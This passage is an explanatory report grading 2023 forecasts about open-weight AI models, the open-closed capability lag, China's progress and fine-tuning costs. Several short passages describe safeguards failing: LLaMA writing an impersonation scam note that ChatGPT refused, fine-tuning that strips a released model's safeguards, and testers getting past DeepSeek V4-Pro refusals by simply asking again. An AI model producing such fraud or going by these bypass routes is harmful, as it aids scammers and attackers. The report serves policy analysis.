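# How accurate were the 2023 policy predictions about the spread of generative AI?

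## What was predicted in 2023, by whom, and how a prediction can be scored

Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or code on request. It became part of everyday politics within months of OpenAI launching the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the following year, legislators, company heads, professors, think tanks, government analysts, banks and international bodies publicly predicted how the technology would spread and how it would affect jobs, elections, crime and security. Many named a year or spoke of the next two or three years, and most of those periods have ended as of December 2026.

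Economists and historians call the spread of a technology from its makers to its users diffusion. For generative AI, diffusion has three steps. A developer releases a model, other people adapt it to their own purposes, and individuals and firms start using it. Forecasters in 2023 often ran these steps and their effects together. Someone who warned that freely available models would flood an election with fake video was assuming that a developer would release a capable model, that adapting it would be cheap, that propagandists would use it, and that voters would see the result and believe it. The warning fails if any one of these assumptions is false, but the other three may still be true, so the steps and the effects need separate scores.

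### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a free research preview and asked the public for feedback. The company had adapted it from a model that finished training early that year, so part of what seemed new was that people could hold a conversation with it.

In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released a set of language models named LLaMA, but let only researchers it had approved download them. In March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and the link quickly spread across the internet, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Anyone with the right hardware could then run LLaMA without Meta's approval.

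On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held the first of a series of hearings on AI. The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, opened by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and read in a clone of his own voice, which software had made from his Senate speeches. The witnesses were Sam Altman, head of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University; and Christina Montgomery of IBM. In the transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), Blumenthal urges Congress to act "before the threats and the risks become real". A few minutes earlier he had listed voice cloning, deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, audio or video of real people) and disinformation among harms that "we've seen" already. Much of the year's testimony similarly mixes reports of existing harms with forecasts, and it is often hard to tell which a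 sentence is meant to be.

Three weeks later Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, how the company had weighed the risk of a leak. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported at the time that some experts thought the letter was a danger to developers who share their models openly.

The subcommittee met again on 25 July, four days after seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. It heard Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. On 19 September the Senate Intelligence Committee, chaired by Mark Warner of Virginia, heard Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank; Yann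 LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist; and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University.

The British government published the last large batch of forecasts on 26 October, a week before it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* lists the three papers: a discussion paper on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day; a security assessment that drew on intelligence sources and looked ahead only to 2025; and a set of scenarios out to 2030 from the Government Office for Science. The security assessment is much easier to score than the scenarios, because it makes definite judgements and has an end date. The scenarios describe possible futures without predicting that they will happen, so they contain almost nothing to score.

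### Weights, open models and fine-tuning

Most of the 2023 argument about the spread of generative AI depended on the fact that a language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, its weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. The UK Government's *Frontier AI* describes how developers produce the weights in two phases. In pre-training, the developer runs millions or billions of documents through the model, which has to predict each next word. The predictions start out random and improve as the training process corrects the errors. Nearly all of the computing goes into this phase. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller, carefully chosen set of examples, to fit it to a task or to make it behave as users expect.

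Whoever holds a model's weights can run the model and fine-tune it further. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* uses "open" in this sense. The US telecommunications agency NTIA likewise uses "open foundation model" for certain powerful models whose weights are widely available. Speakers in 2023 usually said "open source", a looser term that can also cover the code and the training data. A closed model stays on its owner's computers. Users send requests and receive answers, and the owner can watch for abuse, change the model or cut off a user's access.

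Blumenthal and Hawley illustrated the difference in their 2023 US Senate letter. ChatGPT refused to write a note from somebody pretending to be a person's son in need of money, but LLaMA wrote it. The senators granted that openness lets outside researchers find and fix faults, and that keeping the best models inside a few companies could entrench those companies, but they worried that nobody can recall a released model. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 study of open-weight models, makes the same point and adds that users can strip out a released model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Its title refers to the many arrangements between fully open and fully closed, one of which applied to LLaMA for a few days before it leaked.

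Bengio combined these facts into a forecast in July 2023. He told the senators that a person could take a company's publicly released model and tune it for trolling at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. Whether the tuning was really that cheap and whether people then did it are separate empirical questions.

### Six kinds of forecaster

The scoring compares six groups. The first three are legislators (such as Blumenthal, Hawley and Warner), laboratory executives (such as Altman, Amodei and LeCun) and academics (such as Bengio, Russell, Marcus and Ding). The other three are think tanks, with Jensen as the example from the hearings; government analysts, including those behind the British papers; and banks, consultancies and international bodies, which wrote mainly about jobs and economic growth.

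Some speakers fit more than one group. LeCun held a chair at New York University while he worked for Meta, and Jensen also taught at a Marine Corps school. Each speaker's group depends on the role in which he or she spoke, so LeCun, who testified as Meta's chief scientist, counts as an executive. This matters because Meta had a stake in the answer. Blumenthal and Hawley pointed out in their letter that LeCun had described open models as key to Meta's commercial success.

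The groups also did not reach their views independently. In July Senator Blumenthal told the hearing that several witnesses had put the worst biological dangers about two years away, so his timeline came from them. Bengio sat on the panel that reviewed the British discussion paper. When a senator, a professor and a civil servant agreed in 2023, they may have been repeating the same opinion, and that kind of agreement should add little to anyone's confidence.

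### What makes a forecast scorable

To be scored, a forecast needs a claim, the date it was made, a horizon (the date by which the claim should come true) and an outcome that other people can observe. Amodei's July warning about biological weapons had a horizon of two to three years. Hawley's remark in May that generative AI could prove one of the most significant innovations in human history had no horizon, and no measurement would settle it.

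When a speaker gives no deadline, the context sometimes implies one. Blumenthal asked the July witnesses about immediate threats to the 2024 election, so the election is the deadline for their answers. If neither the wording nor the context gives a deadline, we note any events that fit the claim but do not score it, because it could be confirmed by later events but never shown to be wrong.

One precedent for this kind of grading is the State of AI Report, an annual industry review. Each edition ends with about ten predictions, which the report's authors grade a year later as hits, partials or misses. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48 percent if only hits count and 57 percent if each partial counts as half a hit. The authors are grading their own predictions, and they advise readers to treat the partials with suspicion.

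The scale for the 2023 forecasts adds two grades, one for claims that are not yet due and one for claims that nobody could check. In the invented examples below, an official forecasts in June 2023 that at least half of a country's hospitals will use generative AI to draft discharge letters by the end of 2025.

| Verdict | When it applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Borne out | The event happened as stated, by the horizon | A count in December 2025 finds 58% of hospitals doing it |
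| Partly borne out | The direction was right, but the size, the actor or the threshold was wrong | The count finds 41% |
| Not borne out | The horizon passed without the event, even if the event came later | The count finds 6%; the share reaches 55% only in late 2026 |
| Not yet due | The horizon falls after December 2026 and the event has not happened | The official had said 2030, and the share now stands at 20% |
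| Too vague to score | There is no horizon, or no outcome that anyone could observe | The official had said only that AI would transform hospitals |

Scoring late predictions as misses can understate how well a forecaster understood the industry. The 2023 State of AI Report predicted that some group would spend more than a billion dollars on training a single model within a year. The report marked this a miss a year later, but spending afterwards passed that amount. The forecast showed a good understanding of the industry, but it would not have been good enough for a legislator who had to decide in 2023 what to do by 2024, and the legislator's use is the one that matters for policy. The tables at the end of the sections on each step and effect list the speaker, date, kind of forecaster, claim, horizon and verdict, so readers can see which predictions came true slightly late.

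The word "could" makes a prediction harder to score than a missing date does. The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* said that by 2026 synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content". That prediction has a date, but a small proportion in 2026 would not contradict it. A "could" prediction is worth scoring only if it claims an ability that somebody can test, such as a model's ability to write a working computer virus. Even then, the judge has to decide whether the claim is about what is possible or what people do.

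### Forecasts with numbers: calibration and the Brier score

A small share of the 2023 forecasts gave probabilities, either as percentages, as in one forecasting tournament, or as words with official percentage ranges, as in the British assessment. These forecasts can be scored more finely than a verdict allows.

One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If someone gives ten events a 70 percent chance each, about seven should happen. Calibration alone is a weak test, because where it rains three days in ten, a person can forecast a 30 percent chance of rain every day and be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which days will be wet.

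The usual remedy comes from meteorology. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it after what he described as half a century of controversy over how to grade weather forecasts; the paper is Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its common form the Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-x_i)^2$$

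Here $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. If a forecaster gives four events probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, and only the first and last happen, the squared differences between $p_i$ and $x_i$ are 0.01, 0.49, 0.04 and 0.16. They add up to 0.70, and dividing by four gives a score of 0.175.

Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25, and random guessing between 0 and 100 percent averages one third, so 0.175 shows some skill. Had the forecaster been 99 percent sure of the second event, which did not happen, the squared gap for that event would have been 0.98 and the whole score about 0.30, worse than answering 50 percent every time. If the true chance of an event is $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $p=q$, so exaggerating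 makes the score worse on average.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, applied the measure to machine-learning researchers' 2016 estimates of when AI would manage 32 particular tasks. Their median forecasts scored 0.19. If they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, or to come that much sooner, they would have scored worse, at about 0.26 or 0.27. That looks like real skill, though the data are thin. Only one task had a forecast above 90 percent, far too few to judge calibration at that end. Levermore judged that ten of the tasks had become feasible, with a 90 percent interval from seven to fifteen, so even the count of what had happened was debatable. Levermore also wanted to compare forecasts from political pundits, professional forecasters and technical experts. The 2023 record allows a rough comparison of that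 kind, mostly using verdicts instead of probabilities.

### What the sample leaves out, and warnings that defeat themselves

Nobody kept a full record of what people predicted in 2023. The three Senate hearings were among many congressional hearings on AI that year. Other witnesses testified on 8 March (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) and 22 June (House Science Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The Senate held two more hearings on 12 September, the day before its first AI Insight Forum (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023).

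Collections by individuals have a different fault in that they favour striking forecasts. *2023 in AI predictions*, published at the end of the year, lists forecasts its compiler found striking enough to set an email reminder for. When a reader objected that the list leaned heavily towards people who expected dramatic advances soon, the compiler conceded a selection effect, since long timelines had seemed the default view and had not stood out. Any sample of memorable quotations leaves out people who expected little to change, and over a year or two they may often have been right. So a high rate of failure among famous 2023 warnings would not show that most people who thought about AI in 2023 were wrong.

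A harder problem is that many of these forecasts were meant to change what happened. The British officials' discussion paper described risks "in order to galvanize action to mitigate them". Amodei told the Senate that Anthropic had already put mitigations into its own models. If a warning leads people to prevent the harm, the prediction is scored as wrong even though the warning worked. Economists and sociologists call this a self-defeating prophecy. A warning can also help bring about the harm, if criminals learn a trick from it that they had not thought of.

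Applied loosely, the argument that a warning prevented the harm it predicted could excuse every failed warning. It is credible only if somebody took a measure before the forecast period ended, the measure addressed the way the harm was expected to happen, and the harm was worse in places or on systems that the measure did not reach. The White House commitments of July 2023 are a fair test. Blumenthal welcomed them but, in the same speech, called them "unspecific and unenforceable" (Senate Judiciary Committee, second *Oversight of A.I.* transcript, 2024). Such promises could hardly have prevented much by themselves, and they applied only to the seven companies that made them, while copies of LLaMA were already on thousands of private machines. The verdicts therefore record what happened. Any measure that plausibly made the difference is discussed beside the verdict but does not change the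 grade.

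## Open-weight models and the gap to the leading models

After the LLaMA leak, people disagreed about whether more developers would release weights, whether open-weight models would become as good as those that companies kept on their own servers, and whether Chinese laboratories would continue to trail American ones. They often conflated these questions, so "open source is catching up" could refer to any of them. The outcomes have differed, and several people who were right about one question were wrong about another.

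### Forecasts about open models

In May 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a Google researcher's leaked memo, "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". (A moat is an advantage that rivals cannot copy.) The researcher thought Google's models were still slightly better than the open ones but that the gap was closing very quickly. Within weeks of the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, volunteers had cheaply made versions that followed instructions as ChatGPT does. The researcher concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and that Meta had gained the most because outsiders were improving its model for free.

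The memo gave one employee's opinion, not Google's, but legislators had noticed the same change in expectations. In September Warner recalled that from November until about May people had expected sheer scale to decide the winners, "and then it switched" (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

Blumenthal and Hawley's June letter to Zuckerberg complained about a release that had already happened, so it contains few predictions to check. Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2, this time for commercial use as well as research. At the July hearing Blumenthal said that Meta had released the first version "with not much consideration of risk". He acknowledged that the second came with more documentation of safety work, but suspected that business reasons were driving the company's decisions.

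The three witnesses that day all worried about open releases, but to different degrees. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Bengio called himself a long-standing advocate of open source but asked whether anyone would allow it for nuclear bombs if bombs were software, a comparison he credited to his colleague Geoffrey Hinton. He wanted companies to stop releasing large pretrained models, and he thought governments could achieve this because very few companies could build them. Russell focused on liability. He said that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets with a warning on the packet, nobody would think the warning excused the company when a customer built a bomb.

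Amodei was the most precise of the three. He thought the open models released up to then carried relatively limited risk, and that the benefits of small and medium-sized ones might well outweigh the harms. But he worried about future releases, because open models were growing and he expected the biological dangers he had warned of within two to three years. He also objected to the term "open source" because it suggests small developers improving each other's work, whereas these models came from large companies that had spent tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training. He thought someone might find a way to release weights so that users could not easily remove the safeguards, and he wanted advocates of openness to work on that problem.

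LeCun, the leading advocate of open models, told senators in September 2023 that "AI is going to become a common platform," and that a platform a whole industry builds on has to be open. He compared it to the internet, whose infrastructure began as commercial software and ended up mostly open because, he said, the open versions were safer and easier to customise. *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023) predicted that one open model would become an industry standard, in place of dozens of companies each building their own. He also argued that by sharing its current tools, the United States could improve its models faster than its adversaries could adopt them.

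Ding agreed with LeCun only in part. He thought openness made sense for shared architecture and protocols, but doubted that it did for particular powerful models. He pointed out that OpenAI could set rules for ChatGPT because it had kept the weights private, and that Chinese developers could not use ChatGPT at all.

### Forecasts about China

Most warnings about open release assumed that American companies would release the models and that others, including China, would benefit. Warner said in his opening statement that he expected more foreign governments to use tools that American firms had released. Specialists said in 2023 that China's own models seemed a lesser concern.

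In June, Ding, the investor Jenny Xiao and Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who was then also on OpenAI's board, published "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" in *Foreign Affairs*. They reported that Chinese researchers they had spoken to believed their country's language models were at least two or three years behind the American ones. Ding, Xiao and Toner also thought China's reliance on reproducing and adjusting foreign research would make it hard for its companies to lead. They were answering American opponents of regulation, who argued that any new rule would let China win the AI race, and they replied that China was not close enough for that.

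Russell had visited China a month before he testified in July. He told Blumenthal that Americans had slightly overstated the threat and that Chinese laboratories had mostly built "copycat systems" that were not nearly as good as those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He said they were not really close on reasoning and planning. He thought China had good researchers but that numerical publication targets were ruining its universities.

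Ding told the Intelligence Committee in September that "there's still a large gap" between Chinese and American language models. ChatGPT beat its Chinese rivals even when the questions were in Chinese. He blamed censorship, a shortage of computing power and a habit of waiting for Western companies to develop new approaches first. He advised the committee to "keep calm and avoid overhyping" China's abilities. His main claim, that China adopts new technology slowly, needs separate evidence.

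### How to measure a lag

A statement that open models are "four months behind" is a statement about dates. To get it, one takes the best open model's score on some test, finds the day on which a closed model first reached that score, and counts the days since then. If $c(s)$ is the best score of any closed model that the public could use by day $s$, and $o(t)$ is the best score of any model whose weights were public by day $t$, the lag on day $t$ is

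$$L(t)=t-\min\{s : c(s)\ge o(t)\}$$

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses Kimi K3.1 Pro as an example. The Chinese company Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November 2026. It scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model, and then it drops. Two correct figures for the same model can therefore differ if one gives the lag at release and the other gives the lag today.

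The measured lag also depends on how strictly one defines catching up. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and estimates how uncertain each score is by repeatedly redrawing the benchmark results at random and recalculating. It counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the redraws. Under that lenient rule, the average lag from January to late May 2026 was four months. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag in the same data was six months.

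The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. Epoch's researchers have seen the same pattern and think this is probably because open developers tune their models more for the public tests. A commenter on the post calculated that one open model could be five months behind or eight to nine, depending on which closed models it was compared with. Someone conceded in reply that some of the thresholds might be judgement calls.

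Closed laboratories also withhold some of their best models for commercial or safety reasons, so a lag measured against public models understates how far open models trail those companies' best models. Testers can also overstate the lag if they put less effort into getting the best performance from an open model.

### The record from 2023 to early 2025

The memo was too optimistic about the first year. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126 on Epoch's index. Falcon-40B, an open model that the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates released that May, scores 104. The French company Mistral's first model, released in September, scores 111. In early 2026, the average gap between the best open and closed models was 8 points. That year SemiAnalysis, the newsletter that had published the memo, called Llama 2 the first open model that approached the frontier, which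 suggests that open models were far behind when the memo came out.

Meta then closed much of the gap. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 405B, which by Raschka's count was 71 days behind the closed model it matched. That model came out the day OpenAI launched GPT-4o, so by July an open model had passed GPT-4, sixteen months after GPT-4's release.

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which scores 133 on Epoch's index, ahead of the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 129. Passing GPT-4o did not mean V3 had caught up with the leading models, because OpenAI had already previewed o1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. The personal web page *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis's main index, puts V3 level with Claude 3 Opus and 9.8 months behind the leading models, the widest gap it records.

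In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that was 130 days behind by Raschka's measure. According to the LessWrong analysis, the gap between open and closed models was smallest around that time. However, Raschka gives a smaller gap for Llama 3.1, and the widest gap on the web page is from only a month earlier. The sources disagree on whether that winter was a high or a low point for open models, but none of them supports the idea that Chinese laboratories were still years behind.

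Epoch AI reported that open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. This average is a useful summary, but it doesn't show the poor first year or the sudden jumps.

### The latest figures

On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the closed models by Raschka's calculation. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, or about six months. Amazon had published Ergo's weights two days earlier.

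The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) that the best open model on hacking and related tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag, about seven months, on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs of half-built pieces.

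Several groups tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, soon after its release in June 2026, and their results show how much the choice of test matters. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, with results from 70 short cybersecurity tasks and from simulated company networks that the model had to break into step by step. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own assessment. The CAISI lags below are the number of months between releases.

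| Who measured GLM-5.2 | On what | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis's general index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
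| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

The longest lag in the table comes from the task that most resembles sustained work, although AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it had few simulated networks to test on. AISI also found that the lag on cybersecurity had narrowed from the six to ten months found for models released in most of 2025. Epoch's later figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 does not show that the lag has widened again, since Epoch used different tests. But AISI had warned that the narrower lag might not last, because in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps it had recorded, and no open model it tested had yet matched them.

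Amodei made another forecast in May 2026, putting China six to twelve months behind the United States on the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The measurements since then overlap only with the lower end of his range. His company sells closed models, so he has an interest in the answer, as LeCun had in 2023.

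### Did open models spread?

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four key releases in 2023, four in 2024 and six in 2025. The 2023 releases came from Meta and Mistral. By 2025 the developers included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and OpenAI, which released its gpt-oss models that August. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the leading models of a year earlier or less, so using an open model does not always require a company's budget.

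Amodei's forecast that open models would grow has come true as well. Epoch estimates that training took $2.4\times10^{23}$ arithmetic operations for Falcon-40B in May 2023 and $5.8\times10^{24}$ for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, about 24 times as many.

No law blocked the spread of open-weight models, so this verdict doesn't need to allow for a warning that changed the outcome. Bengio's remedy depended on a handful of companies that Washington could regulate, but by 2025 most of the important releases came from China. He had also told the senators that safety rules would need China's agreement. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The weights have spread much further than the knowledge of how to make them. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its report lists sixteen notable open releases, none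 of which came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

LeCun's prediction of a common platform is harder to judge, because he gave no date and "needs to be open" is as much advice as prediction. No single open model has become the industry's standard, and many firms build their own, which is roughly the situation he thought openness would avoid. Meta has not followed his advice consistently. Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark model, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service.

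### Did they catch up?

The memo gives no deadline, but its author measured progress in weeks and presumably did not mean a date as late as 2030. The end of 2024 seems a generous deadline. By then the gap had shrunk a great deal but had not closed, so the forecast was partly right.

Two years later the position is similar. Mozilla reported that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on Artificial Analysis's index were closed and the next four were open, though its heading said open models had "caught up". Using data from METR, a group that measures the length of task a model can complete, Mozilla estimated the lag at about 4.4 months. *Kimi K3*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, put the gap at perhaps three to five months after that model's release in July 2026, down from a debated six to nine. Another Interconnects post described open models as being in "a state of perpetual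 catch-up" because each new closed model makes more valuable tasks possible, and Lambert still pays for the best closed models.

The memo's commercial forecast holds up better for routine work. AISI paid roughly $85 for one long test run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated that the run would cost $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did less well. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many everyday tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Many customers therefore have a free model that is about as good for their purposes, as the memo's author expected, while others still pay for the small remaining difference. The author's remark that Meta was the clear winner looked sound when Llama 3.1 came out but has looked wrong since DeepSeek overtook Meta.

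The safety witnesses could be right even if open models stayed months behind the leading ones. A business can safely ignore a model that is four months behind the best, but a hacker who gets last winter's leading capabilities without monitoring gains nearly all the benefit. AISI's researchers therefore treat the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the closed models before attackers have the equivalent. No one has yet met Amodei's challenge to the advocates of openness. AISI's testers found few safeguards in the recent open models, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, they usually got past the refusal by asking again.

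### Did China stay well behind?

The prediction that China would stay two to three years behind was the clearest failure of the three. On that timeline, China would have reached GPT-4's level between spring 2025 and spring 2026, but DeepSeek-V3 passed it in December 2024. Russell had singled out reasoning as a weakness, but eighteen months after he spoke, a Chinese company released one of the first strong reasoning models. By December 2026, the best Chinese open model led the best American one by about three months, which none of the speakers here foresaw.

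The specialists were more accurate about the causes than about the result. Ding said that Chinese laboratories relied on Western companies to open up new approaches, and DeepSeek's R1 did follow OpenAI's o1. Lambert attributes R1 to DeepSeek switching to reasoning models faster than many American companies did, and he sees Kimi K3 as a case of scaling up known methods well. The specialists were also right that Chinese laboratories were short of computing power. Epoch's estimate of the computing power used for Kimi K2.5 is less than a tenth of its speculative figure for OpenAI's GPT-5. Yet the two models' scores are nearly level, at 148 and 150, and Kimi came out less than six months later. The forecasters were wrong to conclude that laboratories that copied would stay far behind, because copying was quick and cheap enough to keep the gap to months.

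Russell and Ding were mostly describing 2023, and their descriptions hold up. The *Foreign Affairs* essay was meant to calm fears that China would overtake the United States, which has not happened, and its argument about regulation may still hold. But the American lead had shrunk to about four months by January 2025, so any legislator who took the essay to mean that the United States was years ahead would have planned on too large a lead.

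| Speaker | Date | Kind of forecaster | Claim | Horizon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google researcher (leaked memo) | May 2023 | Laboratory (employee) | Free open models will match closed ones, and customers will not pay for closed ones | None stated; end of 2024 from context | Partly borne out |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding | June 2023 | Academics and think tank | Chinese models are two or three years behind or more, and will struggle to lead | None stated; mid-2026 from context | Not borne out on the size of the gap |
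| Amodei | July 2023 | Laboratory executive | Open models will keep growing in scale | Two to three years | Borne out |
| Russell | July 2023 | Academic | Chinese systems are inferior copies | None; a description of 2023 | Too vague to score |
| LeCun | September 2023 | Laboratory executive | AI will become a common platform, with an open model as the standard | None | Too vague to score |
| Ding | September 2023 | Academic | A large gap separates Chinese from American language models | None; a description of 2023 | Too vague to score |

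## The cost of fine-tuning a model

Downloading a model's weights is free, but most of the 2023 warnings were about what people would turn a model into, which depends on the cost of changing it. In July, Bengio warned senators about tuned models. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he said that training a large model costs about a hundred million dollars, while tuning a released one is "something very cheap". He added that he did not know how to fix this.

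On 19 September Warner told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had said releases such as LLaMA might now let newcomers in "for pennies on the dollar".

Both statements describe prices people had already paid, so they are easy to check. Bengio's warning also depends on the unstated assumption that people who wanted to misuse a model would bother to fine-tune it.

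### Why tuning costs so little

Much of the saving comes from using less data, since tuning may need only a few thousand examples. Memory is then the main obstacle, because in ordinary training a computer has to hold every weight, the latest correction to it, and running averages of past corrections.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, reduced that burden with a method called low-rank adaptation. A language model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers, or matrices, and multiplies its internal representation of the text by one matrix after another. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in each matrix $W$. Low-rank adaptation leaves $W$ alone and learns a separate correction, written as the product of two thin matrices:

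$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns, then $B$ has $d_1$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_2$ columns. The computer trains $r(d_1+d_2)$ numbers instead of $d_1 \times d_2$. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates the method with matrices about 4,096 wide and $r=8$. With those sizes, the computer trains $8 \times 8{,}192 = 65{,}536$ numbers instead of 16,777,216, or 0.39 percent as many.

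The drawback of this saving is that the correction can change the matrix's output in only $r$ independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that this would be enough, because a pre-trained model already has most of the abilities a new task needs. In their tests on GPT-3, a correction with $r$ of one or two could suffice for matrices 12,288 wide.

The 0.39 percent figure is the share of the numbers trained, not the share of the cost. For GPT-3, the method cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, but it sped up training by only 25 percent, because the computer still has to pass every example through the whole frozen model. It saved much more storage. Each adapted version needed a file of about 35 megabytes on top of the original 350 gigabytes, so a hundred versions would fit in about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

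The frozen weights still take up a lot of memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, May 2023) shrank them by storing each in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so the method spaces those values to suit the weights, which mostly follow a bell curve around zero. It also rescales the weights in small blocks so that one unusually large weight does not reduce the precision of all the others. It converts the weights back to 16 bits whenever it calculates with them, and keeps the small trainable matrices at 16 bits throughout.

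Ordinary fine-tuning of the largest LLaMA model, which has 65 billion weights, needed more than 780 gigabytes of graphics memory, or about 12 bytes per weight including gradients and running averages. The weights take 32.5 gigabytes when stored at 4 bits each, and the whole fine-tuning job fit on one professional graphics card with 48 gigabytes.

### What people paid in 2023

The best-documented price is from Stanford. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 tasks written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 more, with answers, for less than $500. Tuning the smallest version of LLaMA on those examples took three hours on eight graphics cards and cost less than $100. Within days, a programmer used low-rank adaptation, which the Stanford team had not needed, to repeat the training on a single high-end gaming card.

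The leaked Google memo that Patel and Ahmad (2023) published in SemiAnalysis lists training costs of $300 for Vicuna and $100 each for GPT4All and Koala, all from spring 2023, and about $100 for a typical low-rank update. Dettmers and colleagues gave no price, but they tuned their best model, Guanaco, in 24 hours on one GPU.

Alpaca's $600 is about 0.0006 cents for each dollar of Bengio's $100 million, so "pennies on the dollar" greatly overstated the cost of fine-tuning. But the comparison exaggerates the savings, because the $600 excludes what Meta had spent on LLaMA and bought a much weaker model than $100 million would.

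Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca beat text-davinci-003 in 90 blind comparisons and lost 89, but the five student authors did the judging themselves. They also reported that Alpaca often made things up, such as naming the wrong capital for Tanzania. Guanaco reached 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's score on one chatbot test, but Dettmers and colleagues warned that such tests were not trustworthy. In their tournament, with GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4 received a rating of 1,348 and Guanaco 1,022. Under the standard rating formula, that gap means GPT-4 should beat Guanaco about 87 percent of the time.

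The memo's author expected cheap tuning to close such gaps. Because people can add one low-rank update on top of another, the author argued, many small improvements would soon make up for a model's smaller size, and large models would slow their owners down. That forecast failed. Open models approached the closed ones in 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, which is about thirty times the size of the 13-billion-weight models that had impressed the author.

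### Adapting and running models since 2023

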